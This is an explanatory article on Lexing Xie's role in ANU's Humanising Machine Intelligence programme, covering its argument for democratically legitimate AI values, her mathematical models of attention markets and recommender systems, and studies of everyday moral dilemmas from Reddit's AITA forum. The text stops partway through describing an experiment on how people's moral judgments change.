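# Lexing Xie's role in the Australian National University's Humanising Machine Intelligence project

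## The project and Xie's place in it

Humanising Machine Intelligence (HMI) was a research programme at the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra. Its philosophers, computer scientists, lawyers and social scientists studied which moral and social values artificial intelligence (AI) systems ought to embody and how engineers could build those values in. The philosopher Seth Lazar led the programme when it began. By 2023 its director was Lexing Xie, a professor of computer science who studies how attention moves around social media. HMI became the broader ANU Integrated AI Network, which Xie now directs.

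HMI began as an entry in ANU's Grand Challenges scheme, which funds researchers from different disciplines to work together on a large problem. On 19 September 2018 four teams pitched for one award, and HMI went first, according to Higher Education Whisperer's *Humanising Machine Intelligence* (2018), a blog post from that night. HMI had won by 3 October, the date on ANU's web page for the project, *2018 Grand Challenge* (2018). The public launch followed on 9 August, almost certainly in 2019, at the university's Manning Clark Hall. ANU scheduled the vice-chancellor, Brian Schmidt, to open the project and the philosopher Shannon Vallor, then at Santa Clara University and Google, to give the keynote. The invitation doesn't include the year, but ANU (2020) gave 2019 as the founding year in a call for PhD students. Accounts that put the founding in 2018 presumably count from the award.

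At the launch, ANU committed more than A$1.5 million a year to the project for at least three years. In 2020 the team had ten chief investigators (the senior academics responsible for a project), nine research fellows and three PhD students. By April 2023 it had grown from 22 people to more than 40, according to *Humanising Machine Intelligence at the Australian National University* (2023), UT Austin's announcement of a talk by Xie.

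### Whose values

Lazar set out the reasoning behind the project at its launch. Put as explicit steps, it goes like this:

1. An AI system has a picture of the world, which it draws from data that people selected, and goals, which people set.
2. No selection of data or goals is morally neutral. So whoever builds an AI system chooses values for it, knowingly or otherwise.
3. People in any society disagree about values.
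4. A democracy settles such disagreement by voting, and also by deliberation, public discussion, press scrutiny and review.
5. Therefore the values that go into AI should be democratically legitimate.

The first two steps are the easiest to defend. Lazar gave the example of injustice in training data. A system that learns from the record of an unjust society can reproduce the injustice even though nobody instructed it to. In a short statement of purpose, *Humanising Machine Intelligence*, ANU concluded that designers cannot leave values out. They can try to make a system that sees fairly and chooses justly, or they can let prejudice and indifference determine the result.

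ANU advertised all this as designing "Australian values" into AI. Australians do not share one set of values, so an obvious objection is that the project must either assume an agreement that does not exist or pass off the researchers' own views as the nation's. Lazar denied presupposing what the values were, or that there was a single set. He replied that Australia was full of moral disagreement, and that this was exactly why the democratic process had to settle the question. On this reading, "Australian" describes who decides and leaves open what they decide.

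That answers the objection, but it relies heavily on the move from step 4 to step 5. Novels and private schools also carry values, and hardly anyone thinks they need a democratic mandate. The argument needs a further premise, that AI systems exercise power over people who cannot easily refuse it. ANU came close to stating this in 2020, when it pointed to algorithms in welfare, criminal justice and tax enforcement and to the technology platforms that choose what their users see. With that premise, the conclusion looks strong for a welfare agency or a dominant platform, but rather weak for a small firm's photo editor.

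Democratic approval also does not guarantee a good result, since a majority can endorse an unfair system. HMI's researchers recognised this and wanted power to be both just, which they defined as doing the right things, and legitimate, which also required responding properly to the will of the governed. The argument gave HMI an agenda but no method for carrying it out. A parliamentary debate does not produce an objective that a computer can pursue, and Lazar said at the launch that people would first have to understand their values and then represent them in a form a machine could act on. Two years into the programme, ANU still listed as an open question whether designers should aim at moral truth or give due weight to disagreement.

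### Recommendation and its harms

By 2020 HMI had split its agenda into four themes. One concerned power, specifically how governments and platforms use AI and what would make that use just and legitimate. Another, "algorithmic ethics", concerned machines that act without a human decision at each step, such as autonomous vehicles. A third dealt with how people behave around automated systems, on the grounds that even a machine that made perfect moral decisions in isolation could do damage once people with ordinary biases started using it.

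The remaining theme, personalisation, is closest to Xie's research. It centres on recommender systems, the software that determines which items a platform shows to each user and how prominently. A recommender system uses past behaviour to infer what each user is likely to respond to. The platform's owner sets the system's goal, which may be a purchase, a click or more time on the site.

Much of what worried HMI about such software was sociotechnical harm, meaning harm that arises from a technical system together with the people and institutions that use it. For example, a video recommender might gradually lead viewers towards extreme politics. The software only ranks videos, and the harm also depends on viewers who keep watching, producers who supply the material and a company that earns money from viewing time. HMI's researchers had studied YouTube with this concern in mind.

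They also treated attention as a social good that a platform can distribute fairly or unfairly among those who want it. Under this theme, ANU mentioned "work in computational social science on the allocation of attention by major online platforms". The description fits Xie's work well, though ANU did not say whose work it was.

### From popularity models to the directorship

Xie trained as an electrical engineer at Tsinghua University in Beijing and Columbia University in New York, and worked at IBM's T.J. Watson Research Center before moving to Australia. At ANU she runs the Computational Media Lab, which was publishing on the popularity of online items before HMI existed. In 2017 she and her colleague Marian-Andrei Rizoiu studied how much promotion an item needs to reach the top 5% in popularity and why constant promotion is effective, questions an advertiser might also ask. From July 2019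 to June 2023 she led a project on machine learning models of attention in social media "with respect to ethical considerations", in the words of ANU's *Machine Learning in Social Media (2019-2023)*. This shift towards ethics coincides with HMI's first years, which suggests a link, but the dates alone cannot show that HMI caused it.

In July 2019 Xie published *AI and Cars*, her fullest public statement on the values at stake in AI. The essay, a tribute to HMI, grew out of a talk she had given in March at the invitation of "HMI colleagues". She compares machine intelligence with the motor car, mostly through the history of British road law. In 1865 Parliament cut the speed limit to 4 miles per hour, and 2 in towns, and required a man with a red flag to walk ahead of some vehicles. Xie puts this down to lobbying by people with interests in railways and horse-drawn transport. In 1930 Parliament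 abolished the speed limit. Four years later, with casualties at a record 7,343 deaths and 231,603 injuries, it imposed one again in built-up areas.

She draws a lesson about timing for AI: "Let's do better than merely reacting to a record number of accidents!" Lazar made the same point at the launch, when he warned against finding the right values by trial and error. Xie proposes that companies should have to disclose what data they collect and how they use it, much as car makers must meet emission standards. She argues that data protection law falls short because software can infer a person's race or gender even if nobody recorded it. She also asks, without answering, whether practitioners should need a licence and whether the practitioner, the employer or the producer of the original algorithm should be liable for a failure.

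The 1865 law was early regulation, but by Xie's own account it served the car's competitors, so acting early is not enough if the wrong people write the rules. Xie does not develop this point, and her essay never discusses who should decide. Lazar's concern with legitimacy would have helped here. She does raise a related difficulty at the end, which is that car law distinguishes drivers from passengers, but it is unclear which role the user of a recommendation system has and how much that user ought to understand.

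Xie lists more concrete harms in the summary of an Australian Research Council grant under her leadership, reproduced in the grants database CivicGraph. They are market plunges with no apparent economic cause, recommendations that promote extremism, and gig-economy algorithms that lead to workers being exploited. The project seeks mathematical conditions under which such systems stay stable, and mechanisms that make them fairer, more transparent and better "aligned with human values", though the summary doesn't specify whose values.

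Xie's formal position in HMI's early years is unclear. ANU counted ten chief investigators in 2020 without naming them. Neilson (2020), in *Law scholar named chief investigator of AI project*, reported that the lawyer Will Bateman was appointed that May, so the title was not limited to founders. Xie may well have been one of the ten, but her published biographies mention no HMI post before the directorship.

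There is no public date for the handover from Lazar either. He went on to found the Machine Intelligence and Normative Theory (MINT) Lab at ANU, and Cal Poly, a Californian university, later introduced him as HMI's "founding lead". An undated *Researcher Profile*, from about 2021 or 2022 judging by the conferences it mentions, lists him as director of MINT and "a Chief Investigator" of HMI, which suggests he no longer led HMI. Xie was director by 26 April 2023, when UT Austin announced her talk. The handover therefore probably happened between 2021 and early 2023, and someone else may have been director between Lazar and Xie.

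In August 2023, while Xie was director, HMI and the ANU School of Computing offered seed grants of up to A$25,000 each, from a pool of A$200,000, for computing research that took account of its use in society. Under the rules in ANU's *Computing for Social Good Seed Research Grant* (2023), the director chaired the selection panel and could not apply as an investigator. The money came from the school's investment in HMI, according to ANU's *Frequently Asked Questions for HMI-Computing Seed Grant 2023* (2023). Every team had to include someone from computing, and a partner from another discipline was welcome but optional. Michael Barnes and three researchers from the School of Computing won a grant for a project to train robots in public spaces to avoid capturing sensitive information, according to MINT Lab's *HMI Computing for Social Good Seed Research Grant*.

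HMI then became the Integrated AI Network. ANU's *Xueyin Zha*, the profile of a doctoral researcher who runs the network's fortnightly seminar, describes the network as "formerly the Humanising Machine Intelligence Grand Challenge". The name changed after August 2023 and apparently before late 2024, because ANU Integrated AI Network's *About Lexing Xie, Integrated AI's Director* refers to a conference that year as upcoming. The network still covers ethics and regulation, but its remit has grown to include climate science, biomedicine, robotics and creative AI. In her welcome message, Xie says its goal is to bridge disciplines and strengthen connections inside and outside the university. This is a looser purpose than HMI's, and building values into machines is now one interest among many.

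### The shared programme

HMI also ran shared activities, most of them under Lazar. In July 2020 it began a fortnightly online seminar, Data, AI and Society, mainly to give early-career researchers a platform. Lily Hu of Harvard spoke on what "race" means in claims of algorithmic discrimination, and Abhijnan Chakraborty of the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems spoke on fairness in online platforms that serve two groups. ANU's *HMI Data, AI and Society (DAIS) public online seminar series* (2020) does not list Xie among the speakers. She is also not among the people ANU named for HMI's workshops, courses and tutorials of 2020 and 2021, which included a data ethics session with Tiberio Caetano of the Gradient Institute.

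The Gradient Institute is a non-profit founded in 2018 to put ethical machine learning into practice. ANU has a research agreement with it, according to MINT Lab's *Gradient Institute*, and the institute joined HMI members on one of two substantial grants.

That grant concerned insurance. Insurers can use machine learning to predict each customer's risk more finely, which makes pricing more efficient. It may also bring new discrimination and privacy violations, and Lazar warned in the Australian Research Council's *Socially responsible insurance in the age of artificial intelligence* that it could threaten insurance's social function. The council gave A$495,000, the insurer IAG A$350,000 and ANU A$100,000. Lazar leads a team of six, according to MINT Lab's *MINT Leads Successful AUD950k Linkage Project*. The team includes the sociologist Jenny Davis and the lawyer Damian Clifford, both from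 HMI, but not Xie.

The other grant, from the Templeton World Charity Foundation, was for research on moral skill. The applicants worried that if moral judgment is a skill people acquire by making moral decisions, handing those decisions to machines may weaken it. They added that AI systems often deliver verdicts without reasons, so people who defer to them could lose sight of why a verdict is right. The loss would matter most when a system failed on a hard case, because the people who had to step in would have had no practice on easy ones. One remedy the applicants proposed was to have the machine refer a random sample of its decisions to a human. ANU's *Moral Skill and Artificial Intelligence* lists Lazar as director, Claire Benn as co-director, and Colin Klein, Jenny Davis and Toni Erskine as chief investigators, but again does not list Xie.

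An investigator list shows who is responsible for a grant, so these absences are little guide to how much Xie did within HMI. They do mean that her contribution has to be judged on other work. In her Texas talk on 1 May 2023, she selected three projects from those that HMI had "enabled or accelerated". One analyses more than 100,000 stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Klein worked on it with her, making it a clear example of the collaboration between philosophy and computing that HMI was set up to encourage. Another, Smallset Timelines, is a tool that draws the changes made to a dataset as a comic strip. The third is her lab's research on online attention, which HMI may have accelerated but did not start, since it was under way by 2017.

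## How recommendation and popularity steer attention online

Wu, Rizoiu and Xie (2019), in *Estimating Attention Flow in Online Video Networks*, tracked 60,740 music videos on YouTube from September to early November 2018. Each day they recorded every video's views and the videos YouTube listed as relevant to it, before any personalisation. The videos drew 310 million views a day in total, of which the top 10% received 93.1%. A core of 23.1% of the videos, recommended mainly alongside one another, received 82.6%. Links led disproportionately to more popular videos, so a viewer who followed them at random would tend to end up at the most-viewed ones. The researchers then predicted each video's daily views from its own recent views and those of the videos linking to it. Their model's error was 9.66% lower than that of a neural network that did not use the links, and they used the model to estimate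 that recommendation accounted for 31.4% of an average video's views. They could not see individual clicks, so they inferred this share from videos whose views rose and fell together. They estimated that 85.9% of the recommended views came from other videos by the same artist, but views of an artist's videos can also rise together when a new single comes out.

These measurements showed that a few videos received most of the attention, but not whether the same videos would have become popular if early viewers had chosen differently. Music Lab, an experiment that Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published in 2006, had tested this with songs. Visitors to a website could listen to songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked, and some could see how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The researchers split the visitors who could see the counts into separate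 groups, each with its own running count. Seeing the counts made the hits bigger. It also made them harder to predict, because a song could do well in one group and poorly in another.

### A market in attention

Other researchers turned Music Lab into a mathematical model, which Zhu, Cheung and Xie (2023), in *Stability and Efficiency of Personalised Cultural Markets*, extended and analysed. It is a model of an attention market, in which items compete for users' limited attention instead of money. Users arrive one at a time, and each goes through two steps:

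1. The user tries one item. The probability of trying a given item is proportional to visibility × share^r.
2. The user then takes the item up, or doesn't. The probability of taking it up is the item's quality.

Visibility is how likely an item is to be noticed, given its appeal and where the platform places it. An item's share is its fraction of all take-ups so far. The feedback exponent, r, sets how strongly past popularity draws in new users. At r = 0 they ignore popularity, and as r grows without limit they all try the most popular item. Popularity influences users through download counts, likes and other displays of collective opinion.

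Suppose for now that all users have the same tastes. The next take-up then goes to a given item with probability proportional to visibility × quality × share^r. The market is at rest when this probability equals the item's current share, for every item. Dividing both sides by share^r gives share^(1−r) proportional to visibility × quality, and so, for 0 < r < 1:

share ∝ (visibility × quality)^(1/(1−r))

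If visibility × quality is 0.6 for one item and 0.3 for another, they split the market roughly 67/33 when r is close to 0 and the exponent is about 1. At r = 0.5 the exponent is 2 and the split is 80/20. At r = 0.8 the exponent is 5, so the twofold advantage becomes 32-fold and the split is 97/3.

Only the product of quality and visibility matters here, so an item can gain a larger market share through visibility alone. If both items have a quality of 0.6 but the platform gives one half the visibility of the other, the products are again 0.6 and 0.3. At r = 0.8, the less visible item ends up with 3% of the market, even though users who try it like it just as much.

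When 0 < r < 1 and every item starts with at least one take-up, the shares converge on this equilibrium with probability 1. Felipe Maldonado and colleagues had already proved this in 2018. Zhu and colleagues found a new proof, and with it their main result, which is that users behave as if they were jointly maximising efficiency plus (1−r) times diversity. As a formula, the shares maximise:

Σ share × log(visibility × quality) + (1−r) × H, where H = −Σ share × log(share)

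The first sum is the efficiency term, which is highest when all attention goes to the item with the largest product. H is the Shannon entropy, which measures how evenly attention is spread and is highest when every item has the same share. As r approaches 1, the weight on diversity vanishes and the leading item takes all the attention. Each user just picks an item, influenced by what others picked, without trying to balance efficiency and diversity.

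The proof shows that the market follows mirror descent, a standard optimisation algorithm. Each step of mirror descent moves in the direction that most improves the objective, with a penalty for moving far from the current point. If many users choose at once, each round of choices changes the shares exactly as one step of the algorithm would. If users come one by one, the changes are partly random, but each take-up shifts the shares by less than the one before, and the randomness averages out.

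Calling the first term "efficiency" is generous, because it rewards visibility as much as quality. An item with visibility 1 and quality 0.3 has a product of 0.3, so it scores higher than an item with visibility 0.3 and quality 0.9, whose product is 0.27, although users who try the second item are three times as likely to want it. Elsewhere, the paper defines efficiency more naturally as the probability that an arriving user takes something up, which the market does not in general maximise.

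The convergence result can be consistent with Music Lab, where the winners were hard to predict, because it concerns the long run and holds each item's visibility fixed. Music Lab had a finite audience, and on a site that ranks items by popularity, a lucky early lead also moves an item up the page, so popularity helps it both directly and through its position. The result also fails if r is above 1. With r = 2 in the two-item example, the weaker item would be expected to win outright if it began with more than two-thirds of the take-ups.

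### When tastes differ

Users want different things, and personalised recommendation is meant to act on those differences. Zhu and colleagues therefore divided users into types, each with its own visibility and quality for every item. They proved that the market converges to a single equilibrium in two special cases, both of which require r to be below 1 and the same for all users. In the first, the types differ in what they like, but each item is equally visible to every type. The market then behaves as though all users were identical, with each item's quality averaged across the types. In the second, visibility differs between types but quality does not.

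A personalised platform usually has both kinds of difference, and the results for that case are weaker. An equilibrium exists as long as every type's r lies between 0 and 1. It maximises a weighted product of the types' utilities, which economists call Nash social welfare and consider a good compromise between fairness and efficiency. However, the weights depend on the equilibrium itself, so nobody can write down the objective without already knowing the equilibrium. The paper does not prove whether the market reaches such an equilibrium.

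The researchers explored the general case by simulation, using MovieLens-100K, a public set of 100,000 ratings that 943 people gave to 1,682 films. They estimated the missing ratings statistically and sorted the people into 100 groups with similar tastes. Ratings that people had actually given supplied the visibility of each film, and the estimated ones supplied its quality. In each run 300,000 simulated users arrived in turn, and only the top 50 positions in the ranking had any visibility. The team ran each setting 50 times with different random starts and compared three ways of ranking the films:

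- **Random ranking** had the lowest efficiency, measured as the fraction of users who took up a film. Its diversity stayed close to the maximum possible entropy of about 7.4.
- **Popularity ranking** came second on efficiency. A few films came to dominate, and the results varied more from run to run than under quality ranking.
- **Quality ranking** had the highest efficiency. It also kept more diversity than popularity ranking, though diversity fell over time under both.

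In this simulation, personalising for different tastes raised efficiency under quality and popularity ranking, but the choice of ranking method made a larger difference.

However, the simulation gave quality ranking a big advantage by supplying each film's true quality for each group, which a real platform has to learn from people trying things. The simulated users also followed the model's own two steps, so the results show what the model implies for a realistic spread of tastes but do not test whether people choose films this way.

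### When creators respond

In the 2023 model the quality of each item is fixed, but *Dynamics in Two-Sided Attention Markets* (Zhu, Cheung and Xie, 2025) lets creators choose it, at a cost that rises with quality. A creator's expected income is the probability that a user tries the item times the probability that the user then takes it up. The creator picks the quality that maximises expected income minus cost. If the cost is p × quality², where p is a number that can differ between creators, the best quality is the probability of a trial divided by 2p. Creators therefore adjust quality in proportion to their audience, doubling it if the audience doubles.

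That adds a second feedback loop, which can decide who wins. At r = 0.75, two creators with equal costs, equal placement and equal, fixed quality would each end up with half the market, whatever their starting shares. If they can adjust their quality as above and one begins with 55% of the trials, the paper's update rule gives that creator about 82% after five rounds and 97% after seven, because the early leader can afford to improve and the other cannot. If r were below 0.5, the lead would shrink and the two would finish level.

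Zhu and colleagues again found a single function that the choices of users and creators together reduce, step by step, until the market settles at a low point. This potential function has four parts: the gap between where the platform directs attention and where users spend it, the expected (log) quality of what users try, the cost of production, and entropy. Although entropy now counts against an outcome, the first part favours an even spread, so the net weight on diversity is 1−r, as in the 2023 result.

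This function, however, can have several low points. It has only one if creators do not change their quality too sharply when their audience changes. Otherwise, the starting conditions can determine where the market settles. The researchers illustrated this with three items and several starting points. At r = 0.1, the market settled at the same point from every start. At r = 0.38, it could settle at different points, and at r = 0.5, it moved towards the edge, where some items lose their entire audience.

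The platform can also influence the market by changing its ranking as the market develops. Popularity ranking sets visibility in proportion to share^β, which has the same effect as raising the feedback exponent from r to r + β. This quantifies the double action of popularity. In the two-item example with fixed quality, adding popularity ranking with β = 0.3 to a market at r = 0.5 moves the split from 80/20 to 97/3. A platform can also push popular items down by making β negative. For the two creators at r = 0.75, β = −0.3 would lower the effective exponent to 0.45 and return them to an even split.

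Quality ranking puts more weight on quality and production cost without adding to the tendency towards concentration, so Zhu and colleagues considered it the more desirable policy. They also proved that a platform can combine the two rankings to reshape the potential function and set how fast the market moves. A platform could in principle choose an outcome and work out which ranking would produce it, but it would need to know r and the creators' costs, neither of which it can observe directly.

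In a simulation with 50 creators, the most efficient policy was ranking by a mixture of quality and popularity, followed by popularity alone, quality alone, and a fixed ranking. The mixture also concentrated attention the most. Quality ranking had beaten popularity ranking in the 2023 simulation, so the earlier result depended on quality being fixed.

Under each policy, all 100 random starts in the main run led to the same equilibrium. This was to be expected, because the run used r = 0.3, mild ranking policies (exponents of 0.1) and costs that rise with the square of quality. With such costs, the condition for a single low point under a fixed ranking is r ≤ 0.5, and the other three policies also meet their own versions of this condition. The run is therefore little evidence of how common multiple outcomes are on real platforms.

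### From concentration to harm

The models bear directly on one of HMI's concerns, the fair distribution of attention. They show how two equally good items can end up with very different audiences, and how much of the difference comes from placement and popularity. They also show that a platform's ranking policy can widen or narrow the gap. A creator could use these findings to contest a platform's claim that its hits are simply the best items.

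These models do not account for whether watching an extremist video benefits viewers or leads them to hurt someone else. In the models, "quality" is the probability that someone who tries an item takes it up, and efficiency measures total take-up. If viewers who start an extremist video tend to finish it, the video counts as high-quality and showing it makes the market more efficient. The 2025 model gives each item a single number for quality, so it cannot represent a video as both gripping and false. The diversity measure, entropy, does not correct for this because it depends only on how evenly attention is spread. Ten extremist channels with equal audiences score the same as ten unrelated channels with equal audiences.

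A deeper problem with the 2023 model is that its users never change. Each user arrives with fixed tastes, chooses once and leaves, so only the popularity of the items builds up. The model can therefore explain why an extremist video becomes popular, but it can't explain how someone becomes an extremist over months of viewing, which is largely what concerns people about recommendation and extremism.

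The models could still be useful once somebody else has identified the harmful items. At r = 0.8, halving an item's visibility cuts its share relative to every other item by a factor of 32, so a modest demotion could be very effective. But the formula works equally well on an item that a platform dislikes for commercial or political reasons. Whoever controls the ranking chooses what to demote, since the mathematics doesn't determine it, and HMI's aim of democratically legitimate values would have to apply to that choice.

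Attention models can represent extremism more directly. Calderon, Ram and Rizoiu (2022), at the University of Technology Sydney, modelled competition between opinions instead of individual items. They built the model to evaluate whether "positive interventions", which add attention to the system to boost chosen opinions, work against online extremism. Rizoiu also co-wrote the YouTube study with Xie.

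Xie's grants have aims well beyond those of the two market papers. Her Australian Research Council grant on market interactions, held with Yun Kuen Cheung, her co-author on both papers, is worth A$521,114 and runs from 2024 to the end of 2026, according to Research Data Australia's *Interactions of Human and Machine Intelligence in Modern Economic Systems*. The grant's summary mentions recommendations that promote extremism. Its aims include stability and fairness, and ANU's *Interactions of Human and Machine Intelligence in Modern Economic Systems* adds efficiency and a promise of software to diagnose problems in online economies. The 2023 paper came before the grant. The 2025 paper appeared during it and makes real progress on stability and efficiency, but it leaves the fairness of creators' rewards to future work and does not deal with extremism.

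A separate project that Xie leads, an Australian Research Council fellowship according to CivicGraph, has a similar gap. ANU's *Computational Mechanisms of Online Attention Markets* cites the spread of falsehoods and harmful messages as the reason for the work, and argues that nobody can stop content from going viral without first predicting attention on a mass scale. That is a fair case for starting with the mathematics of popularity, but it means the work on harm is still to come.

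The papers' acknowledgements do not mention HMI. Wu and colleagues credited a US Air Force research office, the Australian Research Council and a Google PhD fellowship. The 2023 paper credits a US Air Force grant, which Cheung and Xie list in *Economic Views of Large-Scale Online Behaviors* as "Linking Online Engagement to Pandemic Responses". The 2025 paper names no funder alongside its main text. HMI may have helped in ways that acknowledgements rarely record, such as Xie's time or conversations with its philosophers, but there is no sign that it paid for the research.

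## What 100,000 everyday moral dilemmas show

HMI's influence is easier to trace in Xie's research on moral dilemmas than in her work on attention. Colin Klein, the philosopher on HMI's moral-skill grant, co-wrote all three main papers. In the first two, he and his co-authors thank HMI or its members for comments. The research draws on r/AmItheAsshole (AITA), the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong.

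### From trolley problems to Reddit

Philosophers and psychologists have long relied on trolley problems, in which someone must decide whether to sacrifice one stranger to save five. These cases are clear because they leave out almost everything except the clash of principles. In *Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-life Moral Dilemmas*, Nguyen, Lyall and colleagues (2022) wanted to study the messier, lower-stakes conflicts that preoccupy most people most of the time, such as trouble with in-laws or a quarrel over the office fridge.

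They also doubted the usual methods. People in an experiment may adjust their answers to suit the experimenter, and they receive a problem that somebody else has framed, although working out what the problem is can be much of the difficulty. On AITA, someone involved in the conflict describes it to peers, who can question or reframe the account. The forum also offered computer scientists far more text and judgments than a laboratory could collect. The group hoped that understanding everyday dilemmas better would help people design AI systems that can deal with complicated human situations.

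When the group moved to AITA, it needed a looser definition of a dilemma. Philosophers usually reserve the word for cases where a person has a duty to do each of two things but cannot do both. The group also included cases where neither action is required, but one would earn praise and the other blame.

AITA users judge a post by commenting with one of five tags: the poster is at fault, the poster is not at fault, everyone is at fault, nobody is at fault, or more information is needed. Other users vote the comments up or down. After 18 hours, a bot displays the tag from the highest-scoring comment as the official verdict. A thread that split 52 to 48 can therefore get the same verdict as one that split 99 to 1.

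### Mapping the topics

Nguyen and colleagues collected posts from June 2013 to April 2020. They removed moderators' notices, very short posts and posts with fewer than ten comments, which left 108,307 posts and almost 9 million comments. They used the 102,998 posts from before 2020 to find topics and kept the other 5,309 for testing.

The researchers found the topics using latent Dirichlet allocation, a standard statistical model that ignores word order and forms clusters of words that tend to appear in the same posts. It produces two sets of probabilities: how likely each word is within a cluster, and how strongly each post belongs to each cluster, since a post can belong partly to several. The researchers had to choose the number of clusters. The model predicted unseen text best with about 40, but some of those clusters were uninformative and contained more than 15% of all posts, so they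 chose 70.

Six of the authors, including philosophers, then named the clusters. Three people independently examined each cluster's ten most probable words and six sample posts. They agreed exactly on 17 clusters and differed only in wording on 41. They settled nine more by discussion and gave up on three. Merging clusters with the same name left 47 topics, which covered 93.5% of the posts. The topics include family, money, manners, pets and jokes.

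The team paid 285 people to check the topics. Each person read 20 posts and ticked whichever of four suggested topics fitted, or "none of the above". When the suggestions were the model's top four topics for an unseen post, 81.9% of answers included at least one of the model's top two.

That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because participants ticked 1.75 topics on average, and someone who ticked two of the four at random would include one of the top two five times out of six. The researchers also ran a more convincing version of the test, in which they offered the model's top two topics alongside two random ones. In that version, 88.4% of answers included at least one of the top two. Participants ticked the model's top topic 68% of the time and its second 58%, but each random topic only about 8%.

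### Ordinary topics in combination

The researchers concluded that most dilemmas combine at least two topics. The model usually gave similar probabilities to a post's top two topics, and participants often ticked more than one. However, the evidence for "most" is mixed, because the published percentages imply that only about 38% of answers in the version with random topics included both of the model's top two.

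Some pairs occur together more often than their separate frequencies would predict. The group measured this with pointwise mutual information:

PMI = log₂ [ p(both topics) / ( p(first topic) × p(second topic) ) ]

A score of 0 means the topics co-occur as often as chance would predict, and a score of 1 means twice as often. Race and jokes had a high score, unsurprisingly, since each can cause offence by itself. Race and food also went together, as did restaurants and music, although food, restaurants and music are hardly moral subjects. Nguyen and colleagues suspected that such pairs produce conflict because of the social expectations around them, but did not test this. They also thought that the large number of posts about manners and communication challenged the sharp line some philosophers draw between morality and etiquette.

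The moral argument might change when a dilemma combines two topics, such as family and money. In threads about both, top comments that found the poster at fault used the language of sanctity more often than such comments did in threads about family or money generally. Sanctity is one of the five "moral foundations" in a well-known psychological theory, along with care, fairness, loyalty and authority. If the finding is right, nobody could predict how people judge a family quarrel about money by studying the two topics separately.

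But the researchers detected sanctity with a list of 2,041 words, and counted a foundation as present if a text contained even one word from its part of the list. This is a crude measure of moral content, and it found no foundation in 43% of the top comments. One of those comments criticised an employer for firing a bereaved worker without first giving him a chance to improve, which is plainly a point about fairness. Longer texts are also more likely to contain a listed word by chance. The researchers reported the gaps in coverage and left a comparison with other word lists to future work.

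*Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) addresses the problem more fully with Mformer, a language model trained on 87,135 labelled tweets, news sentences and Reddit comments to recognise the five foundations from whole passages. Mformer outperformed the word lists and changed some of the 2022 results. In judgments about family and marriage, for example, the word list had identified sanctity as a major concern, whereas Mformer identified loyalty. The prevalence of the foundations changed for most of the 47 topics. The finding about family and money relied on the same word list, so its claim about sanctity needs rechecking, but the topics do not depend on the list.

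### Are Reddit's dilemmas everyone's?

People choose to post on AITA, and Reddit's users are younger than the general population. Nguyen and colleagues accepted that neither the posters nor the commenters are a representative sample. They argued that the posts still reflect daily life and reveal the variety of its moral problems, even if they cannot show how common each problem is.

Yudkin, Goodwin and colleagues (2025) tested this independently in *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas*. They sorted 369,161 AITA posts into 29 types of dilemma, such as broken promises and unintended harm. They then asked 510 people, chosen to match the US census, to describe a time when they had worried that they were in the wrong. Types that were common on AITA also tended to be common in this sample, with a correlation of 0.73, and the correlation for how harshly people judged each type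 was 0.68.

This is good evidence that Americans, at least, face the same kinds of dilemmas outside Reddit as AITA's users describe, but weaker evidence that they would agree with AITA's verdicts. The correlations compare averages for 29 broad types of dilemma, so Reddit users and the wider public could rank broken promises and rudeness similarly but disagree about a particular broken promise. A survey of AITA's posts also can't cover dilemmas about violence, revenge and reproductive autonomy, because the moderators prohibit posts on those topics.

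### An experiment on changing minds

The topic study described what people argue about. In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026) tested whether people change their judgments when they learn what others think but not why. Xie supervises Ziyu Chen, a doctoral student, and helped to design the experiment.

The team first built a dataset called MoralMoments, with 135 dilemmas from the 2022 collection and 54,827 verdicts on them. Each dilemma had at least 50 verdicts. The researchers left out rare topics and distressing ones such as death, and deliberately chose many dilemmas on which AITA users were closely divided. They reduced the tags to two verdicts, at fault or not at fault, and calculated two signals for each dilemma:

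- **Controversy** is the share of verdicts on the minority side, from 0 to 0.5.
- **Group certainty** is the share of commenters on one side who sound certain of their verdict.

The side with more verdicts can be the less certain one. In one thread, a poster had called a friend fat after the friend called the poster a twig. Of the verdicts, 54% held the poster at fault, but only 39% of the commenters on that side sounded certain, compared with 90% on the other. The team used a language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, to rate the certainty of each comment, after checking its ratings against those of human experts. They counted comments and ignored votes, partly because the side already ahead tends to attract more votes, much like the popularity feedback in Xie's attention models.

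The researchers recruited 2,159 adults online, mostly from the United States, South Africa and the United Kingdom, and randomly assigned each to one of four groups. Each person judged two dilemmas, for a total of 4,318 judgments. For each dilemma, participants gave a verdict and rated their confidence on a four-point scale. Three groups then saw the controversy, the group certainty of each side, or both, as percentages with rows of human icons. The control group instead chose a topic for the dilemma. Everyone then gave a new verdict and confidence rating.

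A judgment counted as weakened if the participant changed verdict or became less confident, and as strengthened if the verdict stayed the same and confidence rose. Participants who began at the top of the confidence scale could not become more confident, so the strengthening rates cover only the 1,924 judgments that began lower. The weakening rates cover all 4,318 judgments, so the two sets of rates are not directly comparable.

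| What participants saw | Weakened (all judgments) | Changed verdict (all judgments) | Strengthened (judgments with room to rise) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither signal (control) | 5.3% | 3.2% | 8.6% |
| Controversy | 15.9% | 8.9% | 25.9% |
| Group certainty | 10.6% | 6.6% | 25.6% |
| Both | 12.1% | 5.2% | 20.9% |

Participants were randomly assigned to displays, so the displays very probably caused the differences from the control group. The controversy display tripled the rate at which judgments weakened, though it gave no one a new fact or argument. Even so, more than nine in ten judgments in that condition kept the same verdict. The experiment measured only the immediate response, so the changes may not have lasted.

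### What went with a change of mind

The level of each signal was not randomised in the same way, because whether participants learned that most people disagreed depended on the verdict they had already given. Among people who saw only controversy, 27.3% of minority judgments weakened, compared with 7.9% of majority judgments. Seeing the disagreement may account for much of this gap, but people who reach an unusual verdict may be more likely to reconsider it anyway. The researchers adjusted for initial confidence and some personal traits, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

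With group certainty alone, both sides seemed to matter about equally. In the researchers' statistical model, a ten-point rise in certainty among people who agreed with the participant was associated with about 22% lower odds of weakening, while the same rise among those who disagreed was associated with about 23% higher odds.

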